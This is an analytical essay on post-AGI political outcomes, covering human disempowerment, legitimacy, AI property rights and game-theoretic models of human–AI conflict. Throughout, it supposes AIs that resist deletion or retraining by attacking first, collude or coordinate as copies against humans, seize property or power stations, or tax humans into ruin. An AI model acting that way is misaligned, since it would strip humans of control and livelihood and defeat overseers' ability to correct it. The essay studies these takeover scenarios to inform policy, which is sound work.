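Duvenaud, who helped to organise a 2025 workshop on what might follow AGI, wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected". He offered this as his own opinion and added that humanity was not obviously doomed. To him, the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. Relying on property rights is also roughly Hanson's plan. Duvenaud's view is weak evidence that no good path exists, since he says that thinking in the field is undeveloped. One speaker at the workshop, Liam Patell, argued that two rival states could settle into an equilibrium that preserved their citizens' welfare.

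Much of the case for this view shows only that a stable order could leave humans badly off. Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial, but Davidson thinks they have not justified that claim. Humans own the capital, he says, so if AIs earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, copying could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AIs reliably do what people want, is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

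That is a guess about all humans. Davidson finds it much more believable that most people would lose their influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs. This is not much of an objection for someone with no shares and no office, because she could be destitute even if the order were stable and humans were officially in charge of it.

Kulveit replies that even the owners and officials may keep only the appearance of power. The British monarch once had a real say in what taxes were collected and how they were spent. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no say in either. A commenter objects that English kings lost their power in something closer to a violent takeover than a gradual decline, since one was beheaded and another deposed. The objection seems right about how the decline began, though its later stages were fairly peaceful.

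Another participant in the discussion, replying on Kulveit's behalf, observed that people who live on income from capital instead of wages have much more to fear from a single theft, because a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, while a worker who loses her savings can keep earning. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, so the barrier is not permanent, but anyone who buys now has missed years of growth.

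A co-author objected to the comparison with other dangers, arguing that the risk need only be "plausible enough to be worth considering", not as likely as a violent takeover. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to study, especially when the loss might be impossible to reverse, but it is too low for deciding how much growth or freedom to give up to prevent that loss.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline include every feedback that makes things worse and leave out the ones that would slow the decline. People in these stories slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight. He expects major conflict before AI has taken over most functions, perhaps set off by the mere expectation that it will. If he is right, both the quiet decline and the stable order that Hanson hopes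 for are less likely.

Davidson finds the slow pace somewhat reassuring, because people could watch the problem develop and respond with the help of better AI. But their ability to respond would be shrinking at the same time. A general strike can bring down a government in a country where people do 90% of the work, but it might have little effect where they do 2%.

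## The view that human interests must be part of any acceptable outcome

If people might one day be unable to outlast a bad government or bring it down, they should decide beforehand what kind of political order they are willing to live under. The third view holds that an order that leaves out human interests is unacceptable, however long it lasts and however well its other inhabitants live. It does not require human interests to come first, and it leaves open how much of the world's wealth should go to AIs. Some supporters would accept an order in which people live well, while others insist that people must also keep control.

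### What stability is for

Cattle have lived under human management for about 10,000 years. There are roughly 1.5 billion of them today, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Herds do not rebel, and courts settle disputes over who owns which cow. This arrangement has lasted far longer than any state. Suppose AIs kept humans on similar terms, feeding them, protecting them from disease, and killing them young because that was profitable. Almost nobody would call this a good outcome, and it would be worse if it lasted 10,000 years.

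Stability preserves whatever conditions a political order gives people, so its value depends on how well they live. Hobbes and Hanson could both agree, since each wants order for the good it does people. The human farm avoids war and collapse but is bad for the people in it, so a plan for AI that avoids both may still fail to protect people's welfare.

The example doesn't show that people should risk a breakdown to escape a bad political order. When a farm fails in wartime, the animals often starve. People in a harsh but orderly state may reasonably prefer it to a civil war, especially one between machines that don't need crops. The argument is therefore more useful for choosing which order to build than for deciding whether to overthrow an existing one.

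The farm is also easy to object to, because the animals die young. If AIs instead kept humans as good owners keep dogs, humans would have long lives, medical care and affection, but no say in anything. Many people would still object, and they would need a reason other than poor welfare.

### Justifying power to the people under it

One possible reason is that nobody has justified the arrangement to the humans. In the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the British philosopher Bernard Williams agrees with Hobbes that the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation, because a society that has not answered it cannot get far with any other.

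Williams thinks that a group that ends fighting by terrorising everyone else has not solved the problem of order, because its victims still live with the danger that government is supposed to remove. A state therefore owes the people it rules an explanation of how its power solves that problem instead of adding to it, and having won the fight does not count as one. Williams calls this the basic legitimation demand. His example of failure is ancient Sparta, which held a large population of serfs, the helots, by force. According to Plutarch, Sparta's magistrates formally declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not count as murder. Sparta lasted for centuries, but its rulers could give the helots no reason to obey except the threat of punishment.

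An order run by AIs could meet this demand. The AIs might tell people that they live longer and more safely than their ancestors did, and that human governments had come close to nuclear war. Williams asks whether a state's justification makes sense to the people living there, given their history and circumstances, so a legitimate state need not be a liberal democracy. The order in Critch and Tsimerman's robot story covers farmland with solar panels while people starve, and there is no comparable justification for this that would make sense to them.

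People might also accept a justification only because the state taught them to. Williams discounts acceptance produced by the power being justified, and asks whether people would keep their belief if they understood how they came to hold it. Whether they would is already hard to judge, since every society teaches its children to approve of it. If AIs wrote most of the news and taught most of the lessons, human contentment would be very weak evidence that the political order was legitimate.

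In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asks whether groups that tolerate each other would continue to do so if the balance of power changed. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either would stop once it was strong enough to win. Rawls calls such a truce a *modus vivendi*. He contrasts it with stability for the right reasons, in which each side supports the arrangement because it thinks the arrangement is just, and would still do so if it became dominant.

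The distinction matters greatly to a group whose relative strength is falling. While humans still own the power stations and command the armies, they might strike a good bargain with AIs. If that bargain were only a truce, it would last about as long as those advantages. Rawls thought that a truce could develop into something better as people grew used to it and came to value it, but this takes time. The Peace of Augsburg, a settlement between Catholic and Lutheran princes, held for 63 years before the Thirty Years' War began.

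On Rawls's account, an order that a trillion AIs sincerely thought just would still not be stable for the right reasons if its human members had reasonable grounds to reject it. A harder problem for humans is that Rawls designed his theory for citizens who cooperate and contribute throughout their lives. Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that this postpones the claims of people with severe disabilities and leaves out animals. Humans with nothing to contribute to an AI economy could have their claims postponed or left out in the same way.

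David Hume accepted a similar conclusion in 1751. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were far too weak to resist them. He thought people should treat these creatures gently out of humanity but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. To rely on Rawls, then, humans would have to add that justice covers people who can neither contribute nor resist. Many people already believe this about newborn babies and the very ill, but they have never had to apply it to their whole species.

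### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the well-kept humans are unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kind master leaves him alone for years is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, and he thinks it is missed by the common view that a person is free as long as nobody interferes with what she does. Because the slave's good treatment depends on the master's mood, the slave has reason to flatter the master and be careful about what he says.

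Pettit's later example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and customs of the 1870s would support him if he changed his mind. Hanson's retiree with $390 million could be in Nora's position. If the courts and police are AIs that nobody can overrule, the retiree keeps her fortune only as long as they choose to protect it.

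This argument may imply that nobody has ever been free, because it treats the mere possibility of being overpowered as enough to make a person unfree. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson points out that enough people acting together could always overpower any individual, whatever the constitution says. Pettit can reply that millions of strangers who might band together are not yet a master, since they have no common will and would find it hard to organise. That reply works less well for AIs, because a million copies of one model may have much the same goals and could coordinate far more easily.

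Another difficulty is that an AI guardian might be unable to change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues describe ways an institution could hold AIs to a fixed set of goals almost indefinitely, and those goals could include looking after people. Whether the people would then be free depends on which of Pettit's accounts of domination is used. In 1997 he held that power does not dominate people if something forces the powerful to follow those people's interests and opinions, and a guardian of this kind might meet that condition. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, and the guardian would not meet that condition however well it behaved.

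Pettit's argument could also apply to human power over AIs. If some AIs turned out to be persons in the morally important sense, a human who could rewrite or delete them at will would be their master, and they would not be free even if that human treated them kindly. Anyone who objects to human dependence on AIs on these grounds would have to explain why AI dependence on humans is any better, or look for an arrangement in which neither side has unchecked power over the other.

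### Losses that nobody can undo

Many writers on the long-term future count the permanent loss of human control, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers anything that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it instead as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and includes a world locked into a terrible form of society.

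Sienicki and Sienicki apply the idea to people who are alive, numerous and prosperous. For them, control requires working institutions through which people can set important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI, without having to supervise every action or understand every machine.

Disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain influence, so how much influence they have today is a separate question from how likely they are to keep or regain it. From 1999 to 2002, the United Nations held full legislative and executive power in East Timor. The Timorese had little formal authority over their own government but a very good chance of gaining it, and they did. By contrast, a rich electorate that depended on AI systems it could no longer replace might still win every vote it cared about but have a poor chance of keeping that influence for another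 fifty years.

Permanence matters because it removes the chance to correct mistakes. If people had a 1% chance each year of regaining control, they would wait a century on average, which is terrible for those who live through it but short compared with the future of the species. If they had no chance of regaining control, every later generation would have to live with the arrangement and any flaws its founders overlooked.

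However, the definitions don't settle whether comfortable disempowerment belongs in the same category as extinction. AIs built on Earth are arguably intelligent life originating on Earth, so by Bostrom's wording a splendid AI civilisation might fulfil that potential even if humans had no part in running it. Ord intends "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents that humans create. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their classification involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, and that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future would have to classify the outcomes differently. Calling disempowerment an existential catastrophe therefore states this view's conclusion more than it supports it. The argument about correcting mistakes gives the view stronger support and needs no special definition.

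### Is it enough to live well?

Someone who cares only about welfare might see no need for control if a capable AI governed people better than they governed themselves. Suppose an AI guardian rules well but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting to treat people badly, and nobody can correct it once it does. Under human rule, suppose things go wrong ten times as often, with a 1% chance each year, but in any bad year people have a 5% chance of putting matters right. The chance that people are faring badly at a given time is then:

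| Years from the start | Guardian that nobody can correct | Human rule that people can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 17% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The last column settles at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. The guardian is the better choice for roughly the first 180 years and much worse after that. A person might sensibly choose it if she cared only about her own lifetime, but not if she cared about her distant descendants.

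The result depends on the rates, which are made up. If the guardian's yearly chance of going wrong were one in 10,000, it would still be ahead after a thousand years. To stay ahead for a million years, it would need a yearly chance below about one in 5.5 million. Finnveden and colleagues think that advanced AI could make institutions about that reliable. If they are right, the case for control as a safeguard becomes much weaker. But people would have to judge the guardian's reliability without a long record before handing over power, and they could not take the power back if they were wrong.

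People who require control for its own sake would reject even a perfect guardian, because they think running one's own affairs is part of a good life. Most adults would share this view if a wise and generous relative offered to make all their decisions. A sceptic can answer that most people have very little political control now. One vote among 100 million almost never changes a result, and plenty of people live happily without voting. But together those 100 million voters can remove a government, and each of them benefits from that even if her own vote makes no difference. A stronger objection is that some people would gladly accept the relative's offer, and it isn't obvious that those who would refuse it should decide for them.

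Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, takes a position between these two. He expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that he argued in a keynote at the July 2025 workshop that people should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parent and child. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes this as a possible model for coexistence in unequal societies.

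The parent-child model requires more than human welfare, since a good parent not only keeps a child fed and amused but also wants her to make more and more of her own decisions. It does not require human control, because a small child cannot dismiss her parents and few people think this wrongs her.

Children have protections that humans might lack, though. Most parents love their children, partly because they evolved to, and courts can take a child away from parents who mistreat her. Children also grow up and may one day look after their parents, whereas humans would not catch up with AIs that kept improving. An adult who needs a guardian for the rest of her life may be a closer comparison. In many countries a court supervises such guardians because some steal from the people in their care. Ngo's model would probably need a similar court, whose members the guardian did not control.

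It is also unclear where the AIs' affection would come from. According to brief notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, an audience member asked Ngo how to get love and care started. Ngo replied that an earlier version of his talk had described an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He said that combining such inequality with modern egalitarian feeling was new ground and that a lot of work remained, which seems fair.

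The alignment researcher Paul Christiano may have taken the subject further in a talk called "A typical, reasonably-good future", which *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists for May 2026, but no recording or summary seems to be public. In an earlier essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he considered a future in which AIs with preferences unlike ours flourish on their own terms. He called this a plausible "plan B" and thought it very important to work out which AIs people should be happy for. This challenges the whole view, since it allows that a future could be good even if humans did not get what they wanted from it. But he treated it as a fallback, so human interests remain part of the first plan.

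### Human control in company and state policy

Some companies and governments already say that humans must stay in control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The last rule is there because an AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft intends the draft to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

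A model that accepted correction would keep decisions reversible, which matters most to people who worry about permanence. But the code does not specify whose corrections the model must accept. If only Microsoft and its customers can correct a model, someone who loses her job or her benefits because of its decisions has no more control than before. She would need a court or a regulator that could give orders to Microsoft.

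China and the United States discussed the same subject in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that President Xi Jinping said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". The account attributes no statement about AI to President Trump. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day.

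The following day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement. He said both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Involvement is a weak form of control. The human leaders in Critch and Tsimerman's drone scenario are involved, but they cannot call the drones off in time. Xi's phrase is broader, but a government could honour it by keeping AI under the control of a few officials. Most people would then be no better able to contest decisions than if the AI were in charge.

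### A demand that nobody can enforce

If AIs ended up with nearly all the force and wealth, calling the outcome unacceptable would change little. But people still choose how to train AI systems, own the computers those systems run on, and write the laws. While they have the power to refuse, a demand that human interests be part of any acceptable outcome can affect what developers build and what laws legislators pass, even if nobody could enforce it later.

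For the same reason, an outcome can be unacceptable and still be better than some alternatives. If the only choices were extinction and life as well-kept pets, nearly everyone would choose to be a pet. The word is more useful earlier, when people can still compare several plans. It gives them a reason to reject a plan that makes them secure for fifty years by giving up any means of changing course, even if that plan is expected to bring the fastest growth.

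People with little power have sometimes won their demands because powerful people came to agree with them. Enslaved people in the British Caribbean had no votes in 1833, when Parliament passed the act that abolished slavery in most of the empire. Many British voters and politicians had come to think slavery was wrong. Force also played a part, since a huge uprising in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 had convinced many in London that slavery could not last. Parliament set the terms. It paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to the slave owners, and required most of the freed people to keep working for them for several more years.

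## Would laws that protect AIs from one another also protect humans?

If humans could no longer enforce any demand on AIs, some AIs might still enforce rules that protect humans. AIs that own property will want protection from other AIs that could take it. If they settled on a rule against robbing anyone, humans would benefit even if they were weak, did no work and had no friends among the AIs. Hanson's plan for human retirement depends on such a rule.

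### Why law protects people who cannot fight

One writer on an internet forum at first doubted that law could restrain AIs far more powerful than people, but came to think it could after asking why law works at all. In a large group without law, where nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, the strongest coalition robs the others until a stronger one forms, and everyone suffers from the fighting. They would do better if they all committed in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who robbed a weak member would then face nearly the whole group.

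Such laws protect humans as long as a majority, measured by power rather than numbers, keeps its commitment to protect minorities. Breaking that commitment is risky because plotters who want to rob a minority must secretly recruit most of the group. Anyone they approach can expect to be punished for keeping quiet and can avoid punishment by reporting them. Even if the plot succeeded, the winners would belong to a smaller group that had just learned that robbing a minority works, and many of them would have to wonder whether they were next.

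Neither deterrent depends on kindness, so both could restrain AIs that cared nothing for humans. Both could also work when humans are weak, provided that power is spread among many AIs with different interests. Three AIs that together had more power than everyone else could agree on a robbery far more easily than three million could.

"Law" in this argument means the commitment to stop some members from dominating others, regardless of what the statutes say. A parliament that made it legal to rob left-handed people would break that commitment, even if it followed every procedure.

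History is only weak evidence for the argument because sympathy protects people too, as many of Hanson's retirees suspected. A better test is how majorities treat people they dislike, such as criminals or a hated religious minority. The forum writer thinks even these people usually fare much better than they would without law, but admits not having studied the matter closely.

### Why AIs might fear being next

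Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* applies similar reasoning to humans who live entirely off what they own rather than by working. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would give AIs with lasting goals the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose if the property system collapsed.

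Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and could easily win a war over it. Each of their residents would gain about $3,000. He thinks affection for Alaskans partly explains why nobody proposes this, but the larger reason is that owners everywhere would fear for their own property and stop working and investing.

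Assadi does not think respect for property is part of human nature. Hunter-gatherers often expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. He concludes that AIs would not need human instincts to respect property. But the same evidence shows that people can live for a very long time under quite different rules, so AIs might also settle on something other than property rights.

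In the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, AXRP host Daniel Filan objects that, unlike Alaskans, the humans in this future would do no useful work, so AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that most AIs should expect to join that group. He imagines three types of AI: weak A, middling B and strong C. All three have jobs now, but better models keep arriving, and one day nobody will hire an A. The As will then live on their savings, as humans do, so they would be foolish to help set a precedent for taking everything from owners who produce nothing. The Cs may feel safe, but they employ and trade with AIs that don't. If robbing humans led the weaker AIs to strike or demand higher pay, the Cs could lose more than they gained.

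This protection depends on AIs continuing to improve and older ones being unable to keep up. Filan points out that designers could make AIs easy to upgrade, and would have little reason to build a worker that wants to retire. Assadi answers that people might be upgradable too, but this seems much harder, since nobody designed the brain to accept new parts.

Assadi also expects companies to train AIs to hand over much of their pay voluntarily, because otherwise nobody would recover the cost of building them. An AI that did so would have few savings to protect, and so little reason to fear that its own property would be taken next. He expects AIs' values to drift over generations until some keep more for themselves. If so, that fear would start to help protect humans only as companies lost control over what AIs want.

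Assadi considers three alternatives to property rights for everyone. AIs could recognise only the property of a single dominant AI, only that of beings with superhuman skill at coordination, or only that of AIs. A lone AI that outgrew the rest of the economy within days would have no partners to alarm by taking human property, so fear of setting a precedent would not restrain it. In a post last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of the runaway software improvement that might produce such an AI at 5–10%. Claude is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, which makes that estimate look a little low, though it does not show that runaway improvement will happen.

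On the podcast he put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't.

### How much fear it would take

Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, an AI with $99 ends up with $100. Now suppose the seizure also adds a chance *p* that this AI will later lose everything in the same way. Its expected wealth is then:

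(1 − *p*) × $100

| Added chance of losing everything | Expected wealth after robbing humans | Expected wealth if humans keep their property |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 | $99 |
| 0.5% | $99.50 | $99 |
| 1% | $99.00 | $99 |
| 2% | $98.00 | $99 |

Robbing humans is profitable for the AIs if it adds a risk of 0.5%, but loses money if it adds a risk of 2%. The break-even risk always equals the human share of wealth. If humans owned 10%, it would take an added risk of more than 10% to deter the AIs, and if humans owned 0.1%, a risk just above 0.1% would deter them. A shrinking share could therefore make humans safer, but only if robbing a tiny minority alarms AIs as much as robbing a large one.

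The risk of other losses would also protect humans. A war that destroyed more than 1% of the AIs' property would cancel their gain from seizing humans' property. If investors lost a little confidence and growth fell from 20% a year to 19.9%, the AIs would be worse off after about twelve years. For an AI that valued every doubling of its wealth equally, an added risk of about 0.4% that a later seizure would leave it with a tenth of its property would also cancel the gain.

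But only the risk *added* by robbing humans counts. An AI that faced a 2% chance of ruin whatever happened to humans would have no reason to spare them. The average risk across AIs doesn't determine the outcome either. Suppose AIs with 60% of the power see an added risk of 0.5%, and the rest see 5%. The average is 2.3%, well above the dividing line, but the majority still gains by robbing humans. The arithmetic shows how little fear might be enough to protect humans, but it doesn't show that AIs would feel that much, because nobody knows what these risks would be in a society of AIs.

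### When humans still have something to sell

Another argument for AI property rights relies on trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Under current law, a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. This gives such an AI a reason to attack first, and humans who know this have a reason to attack before it does.

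| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not help, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

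Courts can enforce small bargains, though. If AIs could make contracts, one might trade a vaccine for computing power. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, but war remains one too, because either side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help by signalling that humans want peace.

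They point out that the result requires trade with no known end. This condition is hard to meet if humans may become obsolete. Suppose each sale has a 0.1% chance of being the last, because AIs may stop needing anything that humans make. The two sides can then expect 1,000 sales, worth a total of 3,000 to each side. If they return to the original dilemma afterwards, each gets another 1,000. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack today. The figures are only illustrative, but trade can fail to prevent conflict long before humans become useless, if both sides expect that to happen.

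Salib and Goldstein think human work could keep its value for a long time. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because her half-hour is worth $500. Similarly, AIs that were short of chips might pay people to look after servers rather than use chips on robots that could do it better. But if AIs were short of energy, which people also need, they would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that once humans have nothing to offer, private law rights "will generate no human safety".

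That is the situation in which Assadi thinks property rights would still work. The two accounts disagree partly because the trade model treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out any fear AIs might have of one another.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks what might restrain a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson starts with humans who can punish theft and then makes them progressively weaker. If they cannot punish an AI, they may be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If they cannot move, a patient AI will tax them rather than take everything, because people left with nothing produce little the next year. Even an AI with only one chance to rob them might pay for goods in advance if they would otherwise produce only what they needed for themselves.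 Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

He gives a formula for when taxing beats robbing. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* the smaller amount it can take each year afterwards, *T* the yearly tax it could collect instead, and *δ* the value it puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Taxing is at least as good if:

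*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 30, the AI will tax if it values a dollar next year at 78 cents or more today. An AI that never ages and has backups would probably be that patient.

The humans in Thompson's model still produce something. For rentiers, the formula gives the opposite result. Shares and power stations keep earning money after they change hands, so an AI that seized them could collect all of the income every year rather than only a tax on it. *s* would then be at least as large as *T*, and taxing would never be the better choice, however patient the AI was. Rentiers also have no future work to withhold. They might still move their savings to a rival AI that wanted the investment, but they could not move their land.

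Thompson adds that even an AI that enslaved people would have reason to feed, heal and educate them if this raised their output over time. The history of the Caribbean sugar estates is a reason to doubt this.

### A line between humans and AIs

When one group loses its legal protections, others are frightened only if they can imagine being next. AIs could easily take protections away from humans alone, so other AIs might not fear for their own. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast. Many had to sell farms and shops for a fraction of their value. Other Americans kept investing because few of them thought they would be next.

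A clear line between humans and AIs also makes it easier for AIs to organise a plot against humans. If every AI expects the others to side against humans, the line becomes a focal point, and no AI has to risk recruiting others. The forum writer who defended law saw this danger and, like Hanson, wanted to blur the line, adding that having many kinds of AI and human-machine hybrids would help.

Assadi replies that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that wars of extermination are rarer still. AIs might form mixed alliances with humans, or fight mainly among themselves. He thinks the division between humans and AIs would matter most if humans denied AIs any rights. In 1804, after Haiti's former slaves had won independence, their ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered a massacre of the French who remained. The colony's laws had divided people by race, and the killers largely followed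 the same division. The massacre supports the claim that denying rights can make a division dangerous. But granting rights does not remove the division. During World War II, the United States interned Japanese Americans even when they were citizens.

Whether these laws protected humans might depend largely on how AIs justified seizing human property. An ageing AI would have good reason to object if the justification was that humans did no work, because the same argument could be used against it once it became obsolete. It might feel quite safe if the AIs claimed instead that the planet belonged to machines.

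### AIs that act as one

The fear of being next also depends on AIs having trouble trusting one another. A critic on the forum argued that most AIs might be copies of a few models. Two copies with the same goal do not care which of them owns something, so neither has to fear that the other will rob it. Salib and Goldstein likewise treat copies as a single decision-maker if they share goals and can coordinate. Partly for this reason, they would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight.

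Assadi expects AIs to be better than people at reaching agreements, but not perfect. Even completely rational parties can fail to agree when they hide their strength from each other or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AIs might show one another their inner workings, but neural networks are very hard to interpret. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a flaw in it.

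He also denies that a large gap in skill must lead to robbery. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his property. But this comparison depends on police and courts that Amazon doesn't control. If the AIs that were best at coordinating also ran the police, the seller would be in a much weaker position.

Humans take what they want from animals, which might count against Assadi's argument. Assadi answers that people can't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, while AIs and humans can talk. Filan objects on AXRP that a pig seems to understand not wanting to be killed, and people eat pigs anyway. Assadi replies that animals do not themselves follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that their treatment of animals might set an example for AIs. He wonders whether he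 should become vegetarian again. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most are not. If he is right, the fear of setting a bad example has had little effect even on people who know the argument well.

The forum debate that turned to the English enclosures began with an argument that a firm run by AIs with strange goals would struggle to conquer the world, just as a cat-food company would. Its author expects dozens or hundreds of AI designs and a vast number of competing firms. If a cat-food company stopped making cat food and tried to conquer the world, rivals would take its customers, and governments that specialise in preventing coups would probably defeat it.

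Other participants thought the firms could collude against humans. The author compared the firms to lawyers and accountants, who write everyone's contracts and could in theory conspire to take all their clients' money. In practice they just overcharge a little, which is easier and much safer. If copies of one model did collude, other firms could identify that model and refuse to deal with it.

That reply works only while the colluding AIs are a minority. One critic answered that lawyers would be more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else, thought faster and had military supremacy. The cat-food argument also doesn't cover seizures by people, and its author agreed that a human elite could plausibly use AI to dispossess everyone else.

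Copies of one model might still fear the next model. A whole generation of AIs could become obsolete at once and would then need the same protection as humans. They could try to get it by respecting everyone's property. But they could also make sure that their successors shared their goals, or prevent anyone from building successors, and neither would protect humans.

### A tax that ruins people without wages

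One forum participant suggested that AIs could vote to tax land and other property at rates humans could not afford. AIs might then not need to seize anything. The tax would not seem to single anyone out if it applied to every owner at the same rate.

Suppose wealth earns 20% a year, and at the end of each year the state takes a quarter of everyone's wealth. Someone with $100 earns $20 and then pays $30, which leaves her with $90. If she has no wages, she loses 10% of her wealth every year, even if she spends nothing. After twenty years, she has 12% of what she started with. An AI pays the same rate, but if it also saves $100 of wages a year, its wealth settles at $750.

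The tax ruins poor humans only if the state leaves them out when it spends the revenue. If the state paid the revenue out equally to every human and every AI, poor humans could be much better off than before.

The writer who made the cat-food argument replied that other groups could later use the same tactic against whoever had voted for the tax. He thinks property rights last when nobody can be sure of staying powerful, and when owners either dislike risk or gain from investment and trade. He also noted that humans leave groups like the Amish alone. His critic was not convinced that AIs would dislike risk or specialise enough for this to hold. The Amish are also a poor comparison, since they farm, run businesses and support themselves.

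Assadi's argument about obsolescence suggests a better answer. A tax like this would ruin retired AIs too, so any AI that expected to live on its savings should vote against it. It would also discourage AIs from saving and investing. But legislators could avoid the first problem by exempting anyone who had spent ten years working in the new economy, a rule that sounds general but would cover very few humans. They could avoid the second by taxing only land, because the supply of land does not shrink when it is taxed. A solar farm that earned $60,000 a year could afford a land tax of $50,000, but a family living on the same plot could not.

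In principle, the commitment behind law forbids the tax as much as it forbids open robbery. But AIs would have to recognise the tax as an attack before they could come to anyone's defence, so the fear of being next protects much less well against losses that look like ordinary policy.

Assadi is mainly concerned with total seizure of property, but he also expects some wars and revolutions in which people lose part of it. Losing half would hardly matter to a retiree with $390 million, but it could be fatal for someone whose savings just cover her food.

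### What happened in past seizures

Assadi's main evidence that seizure is ruinous is War Communism, the economic policy of Russia's new Bolshevik government from 1918 to 1921. The state nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned most private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. But Russia was also going through a civil war and a blockade, straight after a world war, so the policy caused only part of the collapse. It probably caused much of the fall in the harvest, because peasants had little reason to plant grain that officials would take.

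Those peasants were producers, and the rentiers were the landlords, who had lost their estates without compensation in 1917 and never got them back. By the late 1920s farm output had roughly returned to its pre-war level without them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an economy cannot do without its rentiers. From 1929 the state forced the peasants who had divided up the estates into collective farms, and millions died in the famine that followed. The danger that they would be expropriated next was real, but it had not stopped them from taking the landlords' land.

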